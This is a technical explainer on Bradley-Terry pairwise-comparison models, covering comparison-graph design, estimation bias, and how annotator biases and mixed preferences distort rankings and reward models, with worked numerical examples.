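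Testing Luce's choice axiom requires at least three options. Bakshi and colleagues tested it by giving language-model judges three answers, where the third was either a near-copy of the first or came from an unrelated model. Compared with the unrelated answer, the near-copy raised the odds of judges choosing the second answer over the first by about 10%, so it drew votes disproportionately from the answer it copied. When they compared choices within each prompt, the average effect was about 3% and could have been zero.

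### Independent choices

Suppose annotators choose A over B in 60 of 100 comparisons. If the choices are independent, the standard error of A's win share is 4.9 percentage points. But if 10 annotators each judged the pair 10 times and always repeated their first answer, there are only 10 independent answers, and the standard error is 15.5 points. The score is the same in both cases, but assuming independence in the second would overstate its precision. Real annotators are less consistent than this, but a mood or an unusually friendly clip early in a session can still affect several answers in a row.

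One sign of dependence is more variance around the fitted probabilities than independent choices would produce. In the main dataset of Bakshi and colleagues, the variance was 1.71 times as large as expected, so standard errors should be about 31% wider. In a newer, smaller dataset, it was 1.13 times as large. Extra variance can also come from a poor fit, so it helps to compare bootstrap intervals from resampling single comparisons with those from resampling whole annotators. If the intervals from resampling annotators are clearly wider, answers from the same person are related.

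### Interchangeable annotators

BTL gives each item a single score for all annotators. If half the annotators choose A over B 90% of the time and the other half do so 10% of the time, A wins 50% of the pooled comparisons and the two items get equal scores. Pooled choices can also form a cycle even if every annotator is perfectly consistent. If a third of annotators rank the items ABC, a third BCA and a third CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

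When the groups are known, a researcher can fit the model to each group separately and check how much the log-likelihood improves. In the 90%/10% example with 50 comparisons from each group, twice the improvement is 73.6, whereas it would be around 1 if the groups agreed.

Hidden groups are harder to find, especially when each person makes only a few comparisons. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone cannot identify the mix of preferences in a pool of annotators, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more items.

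### Random assignment

If annotators differ, the scores can depend on who judges which pair. Suppose morning workers choose A over C 80% of the time and evening workers 40%, and each group chooses B over C as often as it chooses A over C. If the groups are equally large and pairs are assigned at random, A and B each beat C 60% of the time and get equal scores. If morning workers judge only A against C and evening workers only B against C, A beats C 80% of the time and B beats C 40% of the time. The fitted model then puts A 1.79 logits above B, although every worker rates them equally.

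A table of who judged which pairs, and when, can reveal such an imbalance, but only for characteristics that the researcher recorded. Random assignment in advance is safer because it gives every pair roughly the same mix of annotators, although they may still disagree.

### What the fit returns when the model is wrong

When no set of BTL scores matches the true win probabilities, maximum likelihood approaches the closest fit, meaning the scores that give the choices the highest average log-probability. Pairs with more comparisons count more in this average, so the scores depend on which pairs the researcher collected. If the model were correct, this weighting would affect only the precision of the scores.

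The 60% cycle gives an extreme example. Suppose annotators compare A with B and B with C 100 times each, but C with A only 10 times. The fit now gives A, B and C scores of 0.30, 0 and −0.30. If A and B are instead the pair compared only 10 times, the order becomes B, C, A, even though the annotators' preferences are the same.

For this reason, some studies adjust the weights. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which people vote on games built by AI systems, weights each vote by the inverse of the probability of sampling its match-up. In the example, counting each comparison of C with A ten times would restore the three equal scores. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) defines its scores as the least-squares fit to the log-odds of all pairs, weighting every pair equally. These scores are defined whether or not BTL holds, though estimates for rarely compared pairs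 remain noisy.

The closest model may not fit any individual annotator. In the 90%/10% example, equal scores were the best summary of the pool, even though every annotator in it had a strong preference.

### Order and distance

Ranking items correctly requires weaker assumptions than measuring the distances between them. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the BTL order is the order of total wins. If preferences also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, then with enough data this order agrees with the majority in every pair, even if the win probabilities don't follow the logistic curve that BTL assumes.

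Weak transitivity does not guarantee this. Suppose A beats B and C 55% of the time each, and B beats C 95% of the time. The majority order is A, B, C. But with 100 comparisons per pair, A has 110 wins, B has 140 and C has 50, so B gets the highest score. The fitted scores imply that B beats A 61% of the time, although A wins 55% of their comparisons.

For the distances between scores to be valid as well, the curve must be right and annotators must be equally sensitive to a given difference in every pair. A gap in logits measures how consistently people choose one item over another, which depends on both the items and the annotators' attention. If hurried annotators are half as sensitive to every difference, all the gaps shrink by half. The relative distances stay the same, but the scores can't be compared with those from a careful group. If sensitivity varies from pair to pair, even the relative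 distances can be wrong. A top-ten list needs only the order, but a model trained to predict scores between 0 and 1 also learns the distances.

### Violations that leave no trace

Comparisons can reveal cycles and other departures from the BTL model only if the comparison graph contains loops. If annotators compare every other item only with item C, BTL scores can reproduce almost any set of results exactly. Singh and Davidov prove that their test statistic is always zero in this case. Loops also help little when each pair has only one comparison, because one choice is weak evidence of a pair's win probability. A researcher can then pool pairs of the same kind, such as pairs of clips from the same speaker, and check whether the model's predictions are off on average.

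Uneven attention can also distort the scores without showing up in the model's fit. Suppose that A would score 1, B 0.5 and C 0 if annotators judged carefully, but they give the comparison of A with C only a fifth of their usual attention. If the log-odds shrink in proportion, A beats C 55% of the time and B beats C 62% of the time. If A and B are never compared directly, the model fits these results perfectly but ranks B above A. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) analyzes this problem and points out that a result near 50–50 may mean either that the items are close or that annotators paid little attention.

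A bias that all annotators share can leave the model's fit unchanged. If annotators judging friendliness all add half a logit for a smart jacket, their choices still follow BTL exactly, and the scores include that half logit. A good fit is therefore evidence that one scale can summarize the choices, but not that the scale measures friendliness.

### How well the model fits human choices

The Chatbot Arena votes are some of the best evidence on fit because there are so many of them. Bakshi and colleagues found that the odds between related models were about 9% too close to even on the logit scale. Correcting for this barely changed the ranking, and the largest shift was 8 Elo points, or about 0.05 logits. They also tried more flexible models, including one that allows cycles, but these reduced the average penalty per vote on held-out votes by at most 0.0002, from about 1.05. Cycles therefore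 seem to matter little when votes are averaged over many people and prompts.

Reports of cycles in the same arena are less conclusive. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) lists three early chatbots whose observed win rates violate weak transitivity. But if each pair has an odd number of comparisons, three equally good items will show a majority cycle by chance a quarter of the time. *Inclusion Arena* (2025) found more signs of cyclic structure in Chatbot Arena votes than in votes collected inside ordinary apps, but the evidence is a visual comparison of fitted values from different sets of users and prompts. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) rejected strong transitivity in nearly all its tests, but the choices came from language models. None of these datasets involves people judging other people, so they are only indirect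 evidence about traits such as friendliness.

### Less restrictive models

Fang and colleagues describe several models between BTL and one with a separate probability for every pair. Some keep strong transitivity but leave the curve unspecified, and others mix several sets of scores to represent different kinds of annotators. More flexible models need more data, and mixtures are hard to analyze.

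If the researcher knows where BTL is likely to fail, a small correction may be enough. Bakshi and colleagues added four to six parameters to BTL to account for related models or similar answers. This roughly halved the error in the odds between related models on held-out votes, but they could not establish that this improvement carried over to later releases.

A researcher who needs only a ranking can drop the scores. Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, look for the order that agrees with the most individual choices. In the example with win shares of 55%, 55% and 95%, the order ABC agrees with 205 of the 300 choices and BAC with 195, so their method puts A first. The method allows annotators to differ in how strongly they prefer one item to another, but its guarantees assume that they all tend to prefer the same item in each pair.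 Finding the exact best order is impractical for large collections, so Zhang and Chen use an approximate search. The method also cannot resolve the 60% cycle, where ABC, BCA and CAB each agree with 160 of the 300 choices.

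## How many comparisons are needed, and between which items?

The First Impressions competition had 49,995,000 possible pairs of clips, and Ponce-López and colleagues had annotators compare only 321,684 of them, less than 1%. With so few pairs, the accuracy of the scores depends on how often each item appears and which pairs the researcher chooses.

### Ford's condition

Lester Ford (1957), in *Solution of a ranking problem from binary comparisons*, gave the condition under which maximum-likelihood scores are finite and, once the arbitrary zero is fixed, unique. At least one item in each group must have beaten an item in the other, however one divides the items into two groups. To check this, one can draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of every comparison. The condition holds if one can follow the arrows from any item to any other.

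Suppose annotators compare clips A, B and C with one another, and D, E and F with one another, but never compare clips from different trios. Adding 5 logits to the scores of A, B and C leaves every fitted probability unchanged, so the data can't show which trio is friendlier. If A then beats D once, the comparison graph is connected, but the best fit puts the trios infinitely far apart because A's trio has won the only comparison between them. If E also beats C, and each trio meets Ford's condition on its own, all six scores become finite. They are still imprecise, because only two choices determine the distance between the trios.

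A researcher can guarantee a connected graph in advance, but Ford's condition also depends on the results. A clip 3 logits above every opponent has a 62% chance of winning all its comparisons if there are 10, and a 4% chance if there are 64. Even a well-designed study may therefore need a prior for its most extreme items.

### Comparisons per item

The standard error of an item's score is about 2/√m logits after m comparisons with items whose scores are similar to its own and already well known. The error is 0.5 after 16 comparisons, 0.25 after 64 and 0.125 after 256, so halving it takes four times as many comparisons.

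Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that no method can improve on this rate. They studied the minimax error, which is the error of the best possible method on the hardest possible set of true scores. For a well-chosen comparison graph, the sum of the squared errors is proportional to

d² / n

where d is the number of items and n the number of comparisons. Dividing by d gives the average squared error per item, d/n. Since each item appears in 2n/d comparisons on average, this error depends only on the number of appearances per item. A study with twice as many items therefore needs twice as many comparisons for the same accuracy, although it has about four times as many possible pairs. Maximum likelihood achieves this rate, up to a constant factor that grows with the range of the true scores.

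Narimanzadeh and colleagues found slightly faster growth. In their simulations and in an experiment with 1,640 comparisons, the number needed for a given labeling quality rose in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 items would then take about 13 times as many comparisons, rather than the 10 times expected from linear growth. The experiment is weaker evidence than the simulations because its benchmark ratings were computed from all 1,640 comparisons and themselves contain errors.

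One possible reason for the extra factor is that random pairing leaves some items out. If 10,000 items appear five times each on average, about 67 of them will not appear at all. For random pairing to cover every item, the average number of appearances per item must grow with log N. A researcher can instead give every item the same number of comparisons.

### The shape of the comparison graph

The same number of comparisons can give much more precise scores with some choices of pairs than with others. The table shows approximate standard errors for 100 evenly matched items when 4,950 comparisons are spread equally over the chosen pairs.

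| Comparison graph | Pairs used | Comparisons per pair | Typical standard error (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 4,950 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Ten random opponents per item | 500 | 9.9 | 0.21 |
| Star: one item meets all the others | 99 | 50 | 0.28 |
| Two complete halves joined by one pair | 2,451 | 2 | 0.74 |
| Ring | 100 | 49.5 | 0.82 |
| Path: each item meets the next in line | 99 | 50 | 1.15 |

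In the path, the estimated gap between the first and last items is the sum of 99 estimated gaps, each with its own error. The standard error of that gap is 2.8 logits, compared with 0.28 if annotators compare every pair. In the graph with two halves, the scores within each half are precise, but only two comparisons measure the distance between the halves. Half the time, both comparisons favor the same half, and the fit has no finite solution.

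Shah and colleagues measure how well a graph holds together with its Laplacian, a matrix built from the share of all comparisons that each pair receives. Each item's total share is on the diagonal, and the negative of each pair's share is off the diagonal. The smallest eigenvalue of this matrix is always zero, and the second smallest, λ₂, is close to zero if a few weak links hold large parts of the graph together. The total squared error of maximum likelihood is at most a constant times

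d / (λ₂ n)

For a complete graph, λ₂ is 2/(d − 1), the highest possible value, which gives the d²/n rate. For a path, a ring, or two halves joined by one pair, λ₂ shrinks in proportion to 1/d³. In the worst case, the total error for these graphs is at least proportional to d³/n, so their disadvantage relative to the complete graph grows with the number of items.

Shah and colleagues also tested graph shapes on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs or the distances between cities, all of which have known answers. For each of these three tasks, the researchers randomly assigned each of 140 workers to one of five graphs. The complete graph gave the smallest errors and the path gave the largest, broadly as the theory predicts.

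For large collections, Shah and colleagues recommend an expander, a graph with few links per item in which every group of up to half the items has many links to the rest. A graph that gives each item several random opponents almost always has this property. In the table, ten random opponents per item give nearly the same precision as all 99.

A star achieves the same rate with even fewer pairs, but every comparison includes the same central item. If that item is 3 logits better than the others, it wins 95% of its comparisons, and each one carries less than a fifth of the information of an even match. A star also contains no loops, so we cannot use it to check whether the BTL model fits.

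Leaving out most pairs is safe only to the extent that the model is right. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) shows that, with unlimited data, a connected graph is enough to determine the win probabilities of the missing pairs for models with a known curve, such as BTL. If one assumes only strong stochastic transitivity, a connected graph may not be enough. It fails, for example, if a large share of the items are never compared with one another.

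### Small-world designs

Ponce-López and colleagues used a small-world algorithm to choose pairs of video clips. They wanted good connectivity, no isolated regions, evenly spread links and short distances between clips. The usual version of the algorithm places the items on a ring, links each one to its nearest neighbors, and then replaces some of these links with links to random items.

The random links matter most for precision. If each of 10,000 clips were compared only with its 64 nearest neighbors on the ring, clips on opposite sides would be 157 steps apart, and errors would build up over those steps. If each clip were instead compared with 64 random clips, those 64 would link it to about 4,000 more, and nearly every clip would be within three steps of every other. A small-world graph with enough random links comes close to this. Its remaining local links form many small loops, which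 help check the model's fit but are not needed for precise scores.

### The budget for 10,000 clips

The organizers needed to know how many videos their budget would cover before they settled on the size of the dataset. The simulations in *Overcoming Calibration Problems in Pattern Labeling with Pairwise Ratings* measured how the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows with the number of videos. The researchers concluded from the resulting empirical scaling law that pairwise labeling was affordable despite the huge number of possible pairs.

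With 321,684 comparisons, each clip appears about 64 times on average. If a clip is evenly matched with its opponents, its score has a standard error of about 0.25 logits. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 1 logit, many comparisons are lopsided and provide less information, so the standard error rises to about 0.28. "Don't know" answers would raise it further.

This is precise enough to order clips that are far apart. Across the whole collection, the fitted scores would correlate at about 0.96 with the true ones, assuming the same spread of 1 logit and a correct model. The scores are much less reliable for close pairs. If annotators would choose one clip over another 59% of the time, a gap of 0.35 logits, the fit will put the two in the wrong order about 16% of the time. Halving the standard error would have required about 1.3 million comparisons.

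These figures also assume that choices by the same person are independent. *Explaining First Impressions* (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018) reports about 2,500 annotators, which comes to roughly 130 pairs each. No two annotators judged the same pair, so the original data can't be used to measure directly how often people disagree about a pair.

Escalante and colleagues report a test accuracy above 0.65 for the reconstructed scores. If this is the share of held-out choices that the scores predicted correctly, guessing would give 0.5. Perfect prediction is impossible because repeated comparisons of the same pair don't always give the same result. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 1 logit, even someone who knew them exactly would correctly predict fewer than three in four choices between random pairs.

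### Choosing pairs as the results come in

All the designs described so far fix the pairs in advance. An adaptive design chooses each new pair using the results already collected. This can reduce the number of comparisons needed, because early results show which items are closely matched, and comparing those items provides more information. The information in a choice is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the first item wins, so one comparison between equal items provides as much information about their gap as 14 comparisons between items 4 logits apart.

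Annotators also differ in reliability. *Bayesian Decision Process for Cost-Efficient Dynamic Ranking via Crowdsourcing* (2016) combines the BTL model with an estimate of each worker's reliability, and uses both to decide which worker should judge which pair next. The aim is to get the most accurate ranking possible on a fixed budget.

The savings depend on the purpose of the scores. A training set needs a reasonable score for every item, whereas a prize committee needs to find only the best few. *Spectral MLE* (2015) points out that scores with a low average squared error can still misidentify the top items. If the tenth and eleventh items are almost equal, telling them apart takes many comparisons between them or with their close rivals, and more comparisons among the weakest items hardly help.

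### Statistical bias in the estimates

Even with fair annotators, maximum likelihood estimates can be statistically biased, meaning that an item's average estimate over many repetitions of the study would differ from its true score. Unlike annotator bias, this bias comes from how the fit handles random error, and it shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

*Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons* (Wang, Shah and Ravi, 2019) studied fits that prevent infinite scores by keeping every score between −B and B. Theorists often assume the true scores lie within such limits. In a simulation with 25 items evenly spaced from −1 to 1, and five comparisons for every pair, the fit with B = 1 systematically underestimated the best items and overestimated the worst. An item with a true score of exactly B can be underestimated but never overestimated, so its average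 estimate is too low.

Removing the limits creates a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose A has an 80% chance of beating B, a gap of 1.39 logits, and they are compared 10 times. Seven wins give an estimated gap of 0.85 and nine wins give 2.20. These estimates average 1.52, although seven and nine wins average to the expected eight. Ten wins give an infinite estimate, so the average over all possible results is undefined.

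As a compromise, Wang and colleagues propose setting the limits somewhat wider than the range of the true scores. The table shows the effect on the same example.

| Largest gap allowed | Average estimated gap | Statistical bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 (the true gap) | 1.14 | −0.24 |
| 2.08 (1.5 times the true gap) | 1.40 | +0.02 |
| 2.77 (twice the true gap) | 1.51 | +0.12 |

Wang and colleagues proved that, when annotators compare every pair of d items k times, the worst bias under the original limits shrinks no faster than 1/√(dk). With wider limits, it shrinks at the rate 1/(dk), apart from logarithmic factors, and the mean squared error keeps the best possible rate. Wider limits had a similar advantage in simulations where annotators compared only some of the pairs, but the proof does not cover that case. Because nobody knows the range of the true scores in practice, Wang and colleagues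 advise choosing generous limits. Widening the limits matters most for items with extreme scores and few comparisons.

### Combining ratings and comparisons

A budget can also be spent on ratings instead of comparisons. Shah and colleagues proved that, with evenly spread judgments, the errors of both methods shrink at the same rate as the number of judgments grows. The better choice therefore depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is, not on the size of the project. Their analysis somewhat favors ratings because it assumes that all annotators are equally harsh.

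*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) measured this noise in seven tasks on Mechanical Turk, turning workers' ratings into orderings to compare the error rates. Direct comparisons gave fewer errors in six tasks. For the areas of circles, the error rate was 6% with comparisons and 17% with ratings. The exception was judging advertising taglines. That task had no correct answers, so the researchers measured how often workers disagreed, which was 44% with comparisons and 42% with ratings. The paper therefore recommends trying both methods on a few items with known answers before choosing one.

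When only the best few items matter, it can help to combine pairwise comparisons with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, as Goldberger and Rudi (2026) do in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*. If a researcher wants the best 10 of 100 candidates, fewer than 1% of random pairs will contain two of those 10, and comparing two weak candidates reveals little about who belongs in the top 10. A few ratings can first identify the likely contenders, and comparisons can then separate the close ones.

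Goldberger and Rudi's method uses the judgments collected so far to decide when to switch from ratings to comparisons. After each judgment, it updates its estimates of all the candidates and the uncertainty of those estimates. It then calculates the expected loss from selecting a candidate who doesn't belong in the top group or leaving out one who does, and chooses the next judgment that should reduce this loss most for its cost. These judgments usually involve candidates near the cutoff. Near the end of the budget, the method switches to choosing whichever judgment should most improve the final selection immediately.

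Ratings and comparisons can also reinforce each other. If A has beaten B, a thumbs-up for B raises the estimate for A, even if nobody has rated A. But ratings also contain information about the average quality of all candidates, which doesn't help to choose between them. Goldberger and Rudi therefore designed their measure of loss so that learning this average doesn't reduce it. Otherwise the method would collect too many ratings.

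In simulations, their method outperformed the few existing alternatives. But real evaluators may not follow the assumed model. A thumbs-up can also mean different things to different people, so the ratings bring back part of the calibration problem. If the early ratings are biased against some candidates, those candidates may get few comparisons in which to show their quality.

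## How does annotator bias get into the scores?

Annotator bias gets into the scores through comparisons between different groups of items. Suppose some annotators who judge friendliness favor young speakers. Let gᵢ be 1 if clip i shows a young speaker and 0 if it shows an older one, and let annotator k see every young speaker as bₖ logits friendlier than the speaker really is. The BTL formula then gives

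log-odds that k picks i over j = sᵢ − sⱼ + bₖ(gᵢ − gⱼ)

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the true scores. If both speakers are young, or both are older, the last bracket is 0 and the bias cancels, just as harshness does. If only clip i shows a young speaker, the bracket is 1 and the whole bias remains.

### A bias that all annotators share

Suppose clips A and B show young speakers with true scores of 1 and 0, clips C and D show older speakers with the same two scores, and every annotator has a bias of 0.5.

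| Comparison | First clip wins, no bias | First clip wins, bias of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A against B (both young) | 73% | 73% |
| C against D (both older) | 73% | 73% |
| A against C | 50% | 62% |
| B against C | 27% | 38% |
| A against D | 73% | 82% |
| B against D | 50% | 62% |

The biased choices still follow the BTL model exactly, but with scores of 1.5, 0.5, 1 and 0. As the data grow, the maximum likelihood estimates approach these scores instead of the true ones. A now ranks above C, although the two speakers are equally friendly. B stays below C because their true gap of 1 logit is larger than the bias. A bias of more than 1 logit would put B above C too.

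If the scores have to sum to zero, the bias raises the two young speakers by 0.25 and lowers the two older ones by 0.25. In a collection with only 10% young speakers, it would raise them by 0.45 and lower everyone else by 0.05, so it would look mostly like a bonus for a few people. The gap between the groups grows by 0.5 in both cases.

Collecting more comparisons makes the estimated gap between the groups more precise but does not remove the bias from it. The table shows typical results when every annotator again has a bias of 0.5 and all speakers are equally friendly, so the true gap is 0.

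| Comparisons between the groups | Typical fitted gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.50 | −0.14 to 1.14 |
| 400 | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.70 |
| 4,000 | 0.50 | 0.44 to 0.56 |

The interval still contains the true gap with 40 comparisons, but not with 400. With 4,000, a researcher would be very confident of a difference that does not exist.

Comparing clips mostly within their own group doesn't remove the bias either, because only the comparisons between groups determine where one group stands relative to the other. If the groups are the same size and only 5% of comparisons cross between them, young speakers win just 50.6% of all their comparisons, but the fit still puts them 0.5 logits ahead, with a larger standard error.

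### Why the data cannot separate bias from quality

A researcher might try to estimate every annotator's bias together with the scores. This fails because the size of the bias is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data could not pin it down. To prove this, choose any number c, add it to the score of every young speaker and subtract it from every annotator's bias. The log-odds become

(sᵢ + cgᵢ) − (sⱼ + cgⱼ) + (bₖ − c)(gᵢ − gⱼ) = sᵢ − sⱼ + bₖ(gᵢ − gⱼ)

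because the terms with c cancel. Each annotator's probability of choosing either clip is the same as before, for every pair, so every possible record of choices has the same likelihood under both versions. No choice of pairs and no test of fit can tell them apart.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben each repeatedly compare the same two speakers, one young and one older. Ana picks the young speaker in 69% of her comparisons, and Ben in 45% of his. Each row of the table fits these results exactly.

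| True lead of the young speaker | Ana's bias | Ben's bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 0.3 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| −0.2 | +1.0 | 0 |

In the first row Ana is fair and Ben is prejudiced against young speakers, while in the last row Ben is fair and Ana is prejudiced in their favor. The data do show that Ana favors young speakers by 1 logit more than Ben does, because this difference is the same in every row.

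Researchers lose even that information if they don't record who made each choice. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) point out that infinitely many mixtures of annotators can then produce the same win probabilities. If young speakers win 60% of the time, all annotators may mildly prefer young speakers, or 60% of them may always choose young speakers and the other 40% never do.

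Test designers have the same problem when they check for differential item functioning (DIF), which means that an exam question is unfair to a group of students. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021) shows that raising a group's average ability by any constant and making every question correspondingly harder for that group leaves the predicted answers unchanged. Designers can resolve the ambiguity if they know of an anchor, a question that is equally fair to both groups, but the result depends on which anchor they use. In a five-question example in *Differential Item Functioning* (2026), switching to a different anchor raises one group's estimated average by 0.8 logits. With pairwise comparisons, too, researchers can identify the size of the bias only by adding an assumption or outside information.

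A gap between groups therefore doesn't prove bias. If young speakers score 0.5 logits higher on average, they may be friendlier, annotators may favor them, or both. Equal averages don't prove fairness either, because a bias of 0.5 logits could cancel out a true difference of 0.5 in the other direction.

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning have named two opposite assumptions that would settle the question. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) illustrates them with predictions of who will reoffend. Police may be more likely to arrest members of one group for the same crime, so arrest records may exaggerate that group's rate of reoffending, and nobody can observe the true rate. The "we're all equal" assumption is that the groups have the same true rate, while "what you see is what you get" is the assumption that the records are accurate. For the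 speakers, the whole gap of 0.5 is bias under the first assumption and friendliness under the second. The choice between the two has to be based on something other than the comparisons. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) argues that some assumption about the true quality, or about how it relates to the measurements, is necessary because the true quality is unobservable.

### A pool with mixed biases

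Annotators rarely all have the same bias. Suppose that all speakers are equally friendly, 70% of annotators have a bias of +0.8 towards young speakers, and 30% have a bias of −0.2. In comparisons between the groups, the first kind of annotator picks the young speaker 69.0% of the time and the second kind 45.0% of the time. If annotators judge random pairs, young speakers win

0.7 × 69.0% + 0.3 × 45.0% = 61.8%

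of these comparisons. The fitted gap is ln(61.8/38.2) = 0.48 logits.

Now suppose the researcher repeats the study with the same clips, question and two kinds of annotators, but reverses the proportions of annotators. Young speakers win 52.2% of the time, and the gap falls by about four-fifths, to 0.09 logits, solely because the researcher recruited a different mix of annotators.

| Annotators with a bias of +0.8 | Young speakers' win share | Fitted gap (logits) |
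|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| 70% | 61.8% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 57.0% | 0.28 |
| 30% | 52.2% | 0.09 |
| 0% | 45.0% | −0.20 |

If 21% of annotators were of the first kind, the gap would be zero even though every annotator is biased, because their biases would cancel. A small change in recruitment would bring the gap back.

The fitted gap is close to the pool's average bias (0.50 in the 70/30 pool) but not identical, because the logistic curve flattens at the ends, so an extreme bias changes the win share less than its size suggests. Suppose 10% of annotators have a bias of +5 and the other 90% have a bias of −0.4. The average bias is +0.14, in favor of young speakers, but young speakers win only 46% of the comparisons and end up 0.16 logits behind, because the strongly biased annotators can't do more than choose them nearly every time.

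Unlike a uniform bias, a mixture produces data that no single set of BTL scores can fit exactly. In the 70/30 pool, a young speaker who is truly 2 logits better than an older one gets an extra 0.41 logits, while one who is 2 logits worse gets an extra 0.56. But the win shares differ by only about a percentage point from those predicted by a constant shift of 0.48, so most studies would have too little data to detect the difference.

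Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the model widens the gap. If five random annotators from the 70/30 pool judge each pair and the researcher keeps only the majority's choice, young speakers win 71% of the pairs, and the gap nearly doubles to 0.91 logits. This happens because the vote discards the minority's choices, which had kept the gap smaller.

### Why the order follows total wins

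If annotators compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores put the items in order of their total wins. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Suppose annotators compare each pair m times. At the maximum of the likelihood, an item's wins Wᵢ equal its expected wins against all other items. Now imagine that each item also meets itself m times and wins half of those comparisons. This adds m/2 to both sides and gives

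Wᵢ + m/2 = m × Σ P(i beats j)

where the sum covers all the items, including i itself. The right-hand side is now the same function of the score for every item, and it rises as the score rises. An item with more wins must therefore have a higher score.

The Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, also produces this order. Each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, so the points are pairwise wins. Hamilton and colleagues note that counting wins is also a strong norm in sports tournaments where everyone plays everyone else equally often, and that Rubinstein derived it from a set of axioms in 1980.

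The proof doesn't assume that annotators follow the BTL model or agree with one another. Whatever their biases, the fit ranks items by how many comparisons they win, and every choice counts equally. An annotator who hates an item and one who finds it slightly worse than its rival both take one win away from it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines how hidden context affects reward models trained on choices from many people. Hidden context is anything that affects the choices but is not an input to the model, such as who the annotator is. In the paper's hypothetical example, a company trains a chatbot to advise high-school students on college admissions and asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid program for low-income students. The chatbot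 learns to mention the grant less, which is slightly more convenient for the majority but seriously harms the students who need the money.

The problem can arise even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average value in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three options, X, Y and Z. X has a value of 10 for 60% of annotators and 0 for the rest. Y has a value of 3 for 90% of annotators and 1 for the rest, and Z has a value of 2 for everyone. Annotators always choose the option they value more. The table shows the results with 100 comparisons per pair.

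| Option | Average value | Wins against the other two | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6.0 | 60 against Y, 60 against Z | 120 |
| Y | 2.8 | 40 against X, 90 against Z | 130 |
| Z | 2.0 | 40 against X, 10 against Y | 50 |

X has by far the highest average value and wins most of its comparisons against each rival, yet Y gets the highest score because it loses to Z less often than X does. If the researcher had left Z out, X would have come first, with a lead of 0.41 logits.

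Annotators can also exploit the rule. If the 60% who prefer X dishonestly choose Z over Y, Y's wins against Z drop from 90 to 30. X then leads with 120 wins, followed by Z with 110 and Y with 70. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this incentive to misreport as a known weakness of the Borda count.

They also tested the effect of mixing in real data, using a public dataset of chatbot conversations. Annotators had labeled half of the comparisons by which answer was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and a third on both, with no labels showing which question the annotators had answered. They then measured how often each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on prompts designed to trick chatbots into causing harm. The rate was 52% for the model trained on helpfulness and 4% for the one trained on harmlessness. The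 model trained on both had learned a compromise that matched neither set of instructions, with a rate of 25%.

Disagreement among annotators doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted order matches the order of average values if annotators' deviations from the average are independent between items and have the same, reasonably well-behaved distribution for every item. A group bias breaks this condition because it moves all the young speakers up or down together. Even when the condition holds, the averages are of the values annotators perceive, so they include any bias that all annotators share.

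More generally, no method can always recover the order of average values from choices alone. In the proof, half of the annotators value one option 3 points above another and the rest value it 1 point below, so the average difference is +1. If half instead value it 1 point above and the rest 3 points below, the average difference is −1, but the choices split evenly in both cases.

### When annotators compare some pairs more often

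The proof requires an equal number of comparisons for every pair. When annotators compare some pairs more often, those pairs count more in the fit, which can change the order. If annotators compare X with Y ten times as often as they compare either of them with Z, X comes first, 0.33 logits ahead of Y.

*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* defines an item's round-robin winning percentage as the share of comparisons it would win if it met every other item equally often. The paper calculates this from the fitted probabilities, so it can be used even when the schedule is uneven. The percentage is easier to read than a score in logits, but it doesn't remove the effect of the schedule, because the fitted probabilities depend on which pairs the annotators judged.

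Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied how far the top-scoring option can fall short of the best one when annotators have different preferences. In their model, each annotator assigns every option a value between 0 and 1 and follows the BTL model with those values. Suppose an annotator would choose an option worth 0 over one worth 1 in 1% of comparisons. If researchers draw the two options in each pair independently and collect unlimited data, the paper's formula guarantees that the winner's average value is at least about 18% of the highest average. If they favor certain combinations of options, no such guarantee exists. Gölz and colleagues consider this a concern for Chatbot Arena, which deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often. Their result describes the worst case and doesn't show that the actual rankings are that far off.

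### When different pools judge different pairs

Who judges a pair can matter as much as how often it appears. Suppose a study recruits two equally large pools of annotators. In the first, 70% have a bias of +0.8 towards young speakers and 30% have a bias of −0.2. In the second, the proportions are reversed. Each kind of annotator then makes up half of the workforce, so the gap would be 0.28 logits if everyone judged random pairs. But if the first pool judges 90% of the pairs that contain one young and one older speaker, the gap is 0.44. A report on the overall make-up of the workforce would not reveal this.

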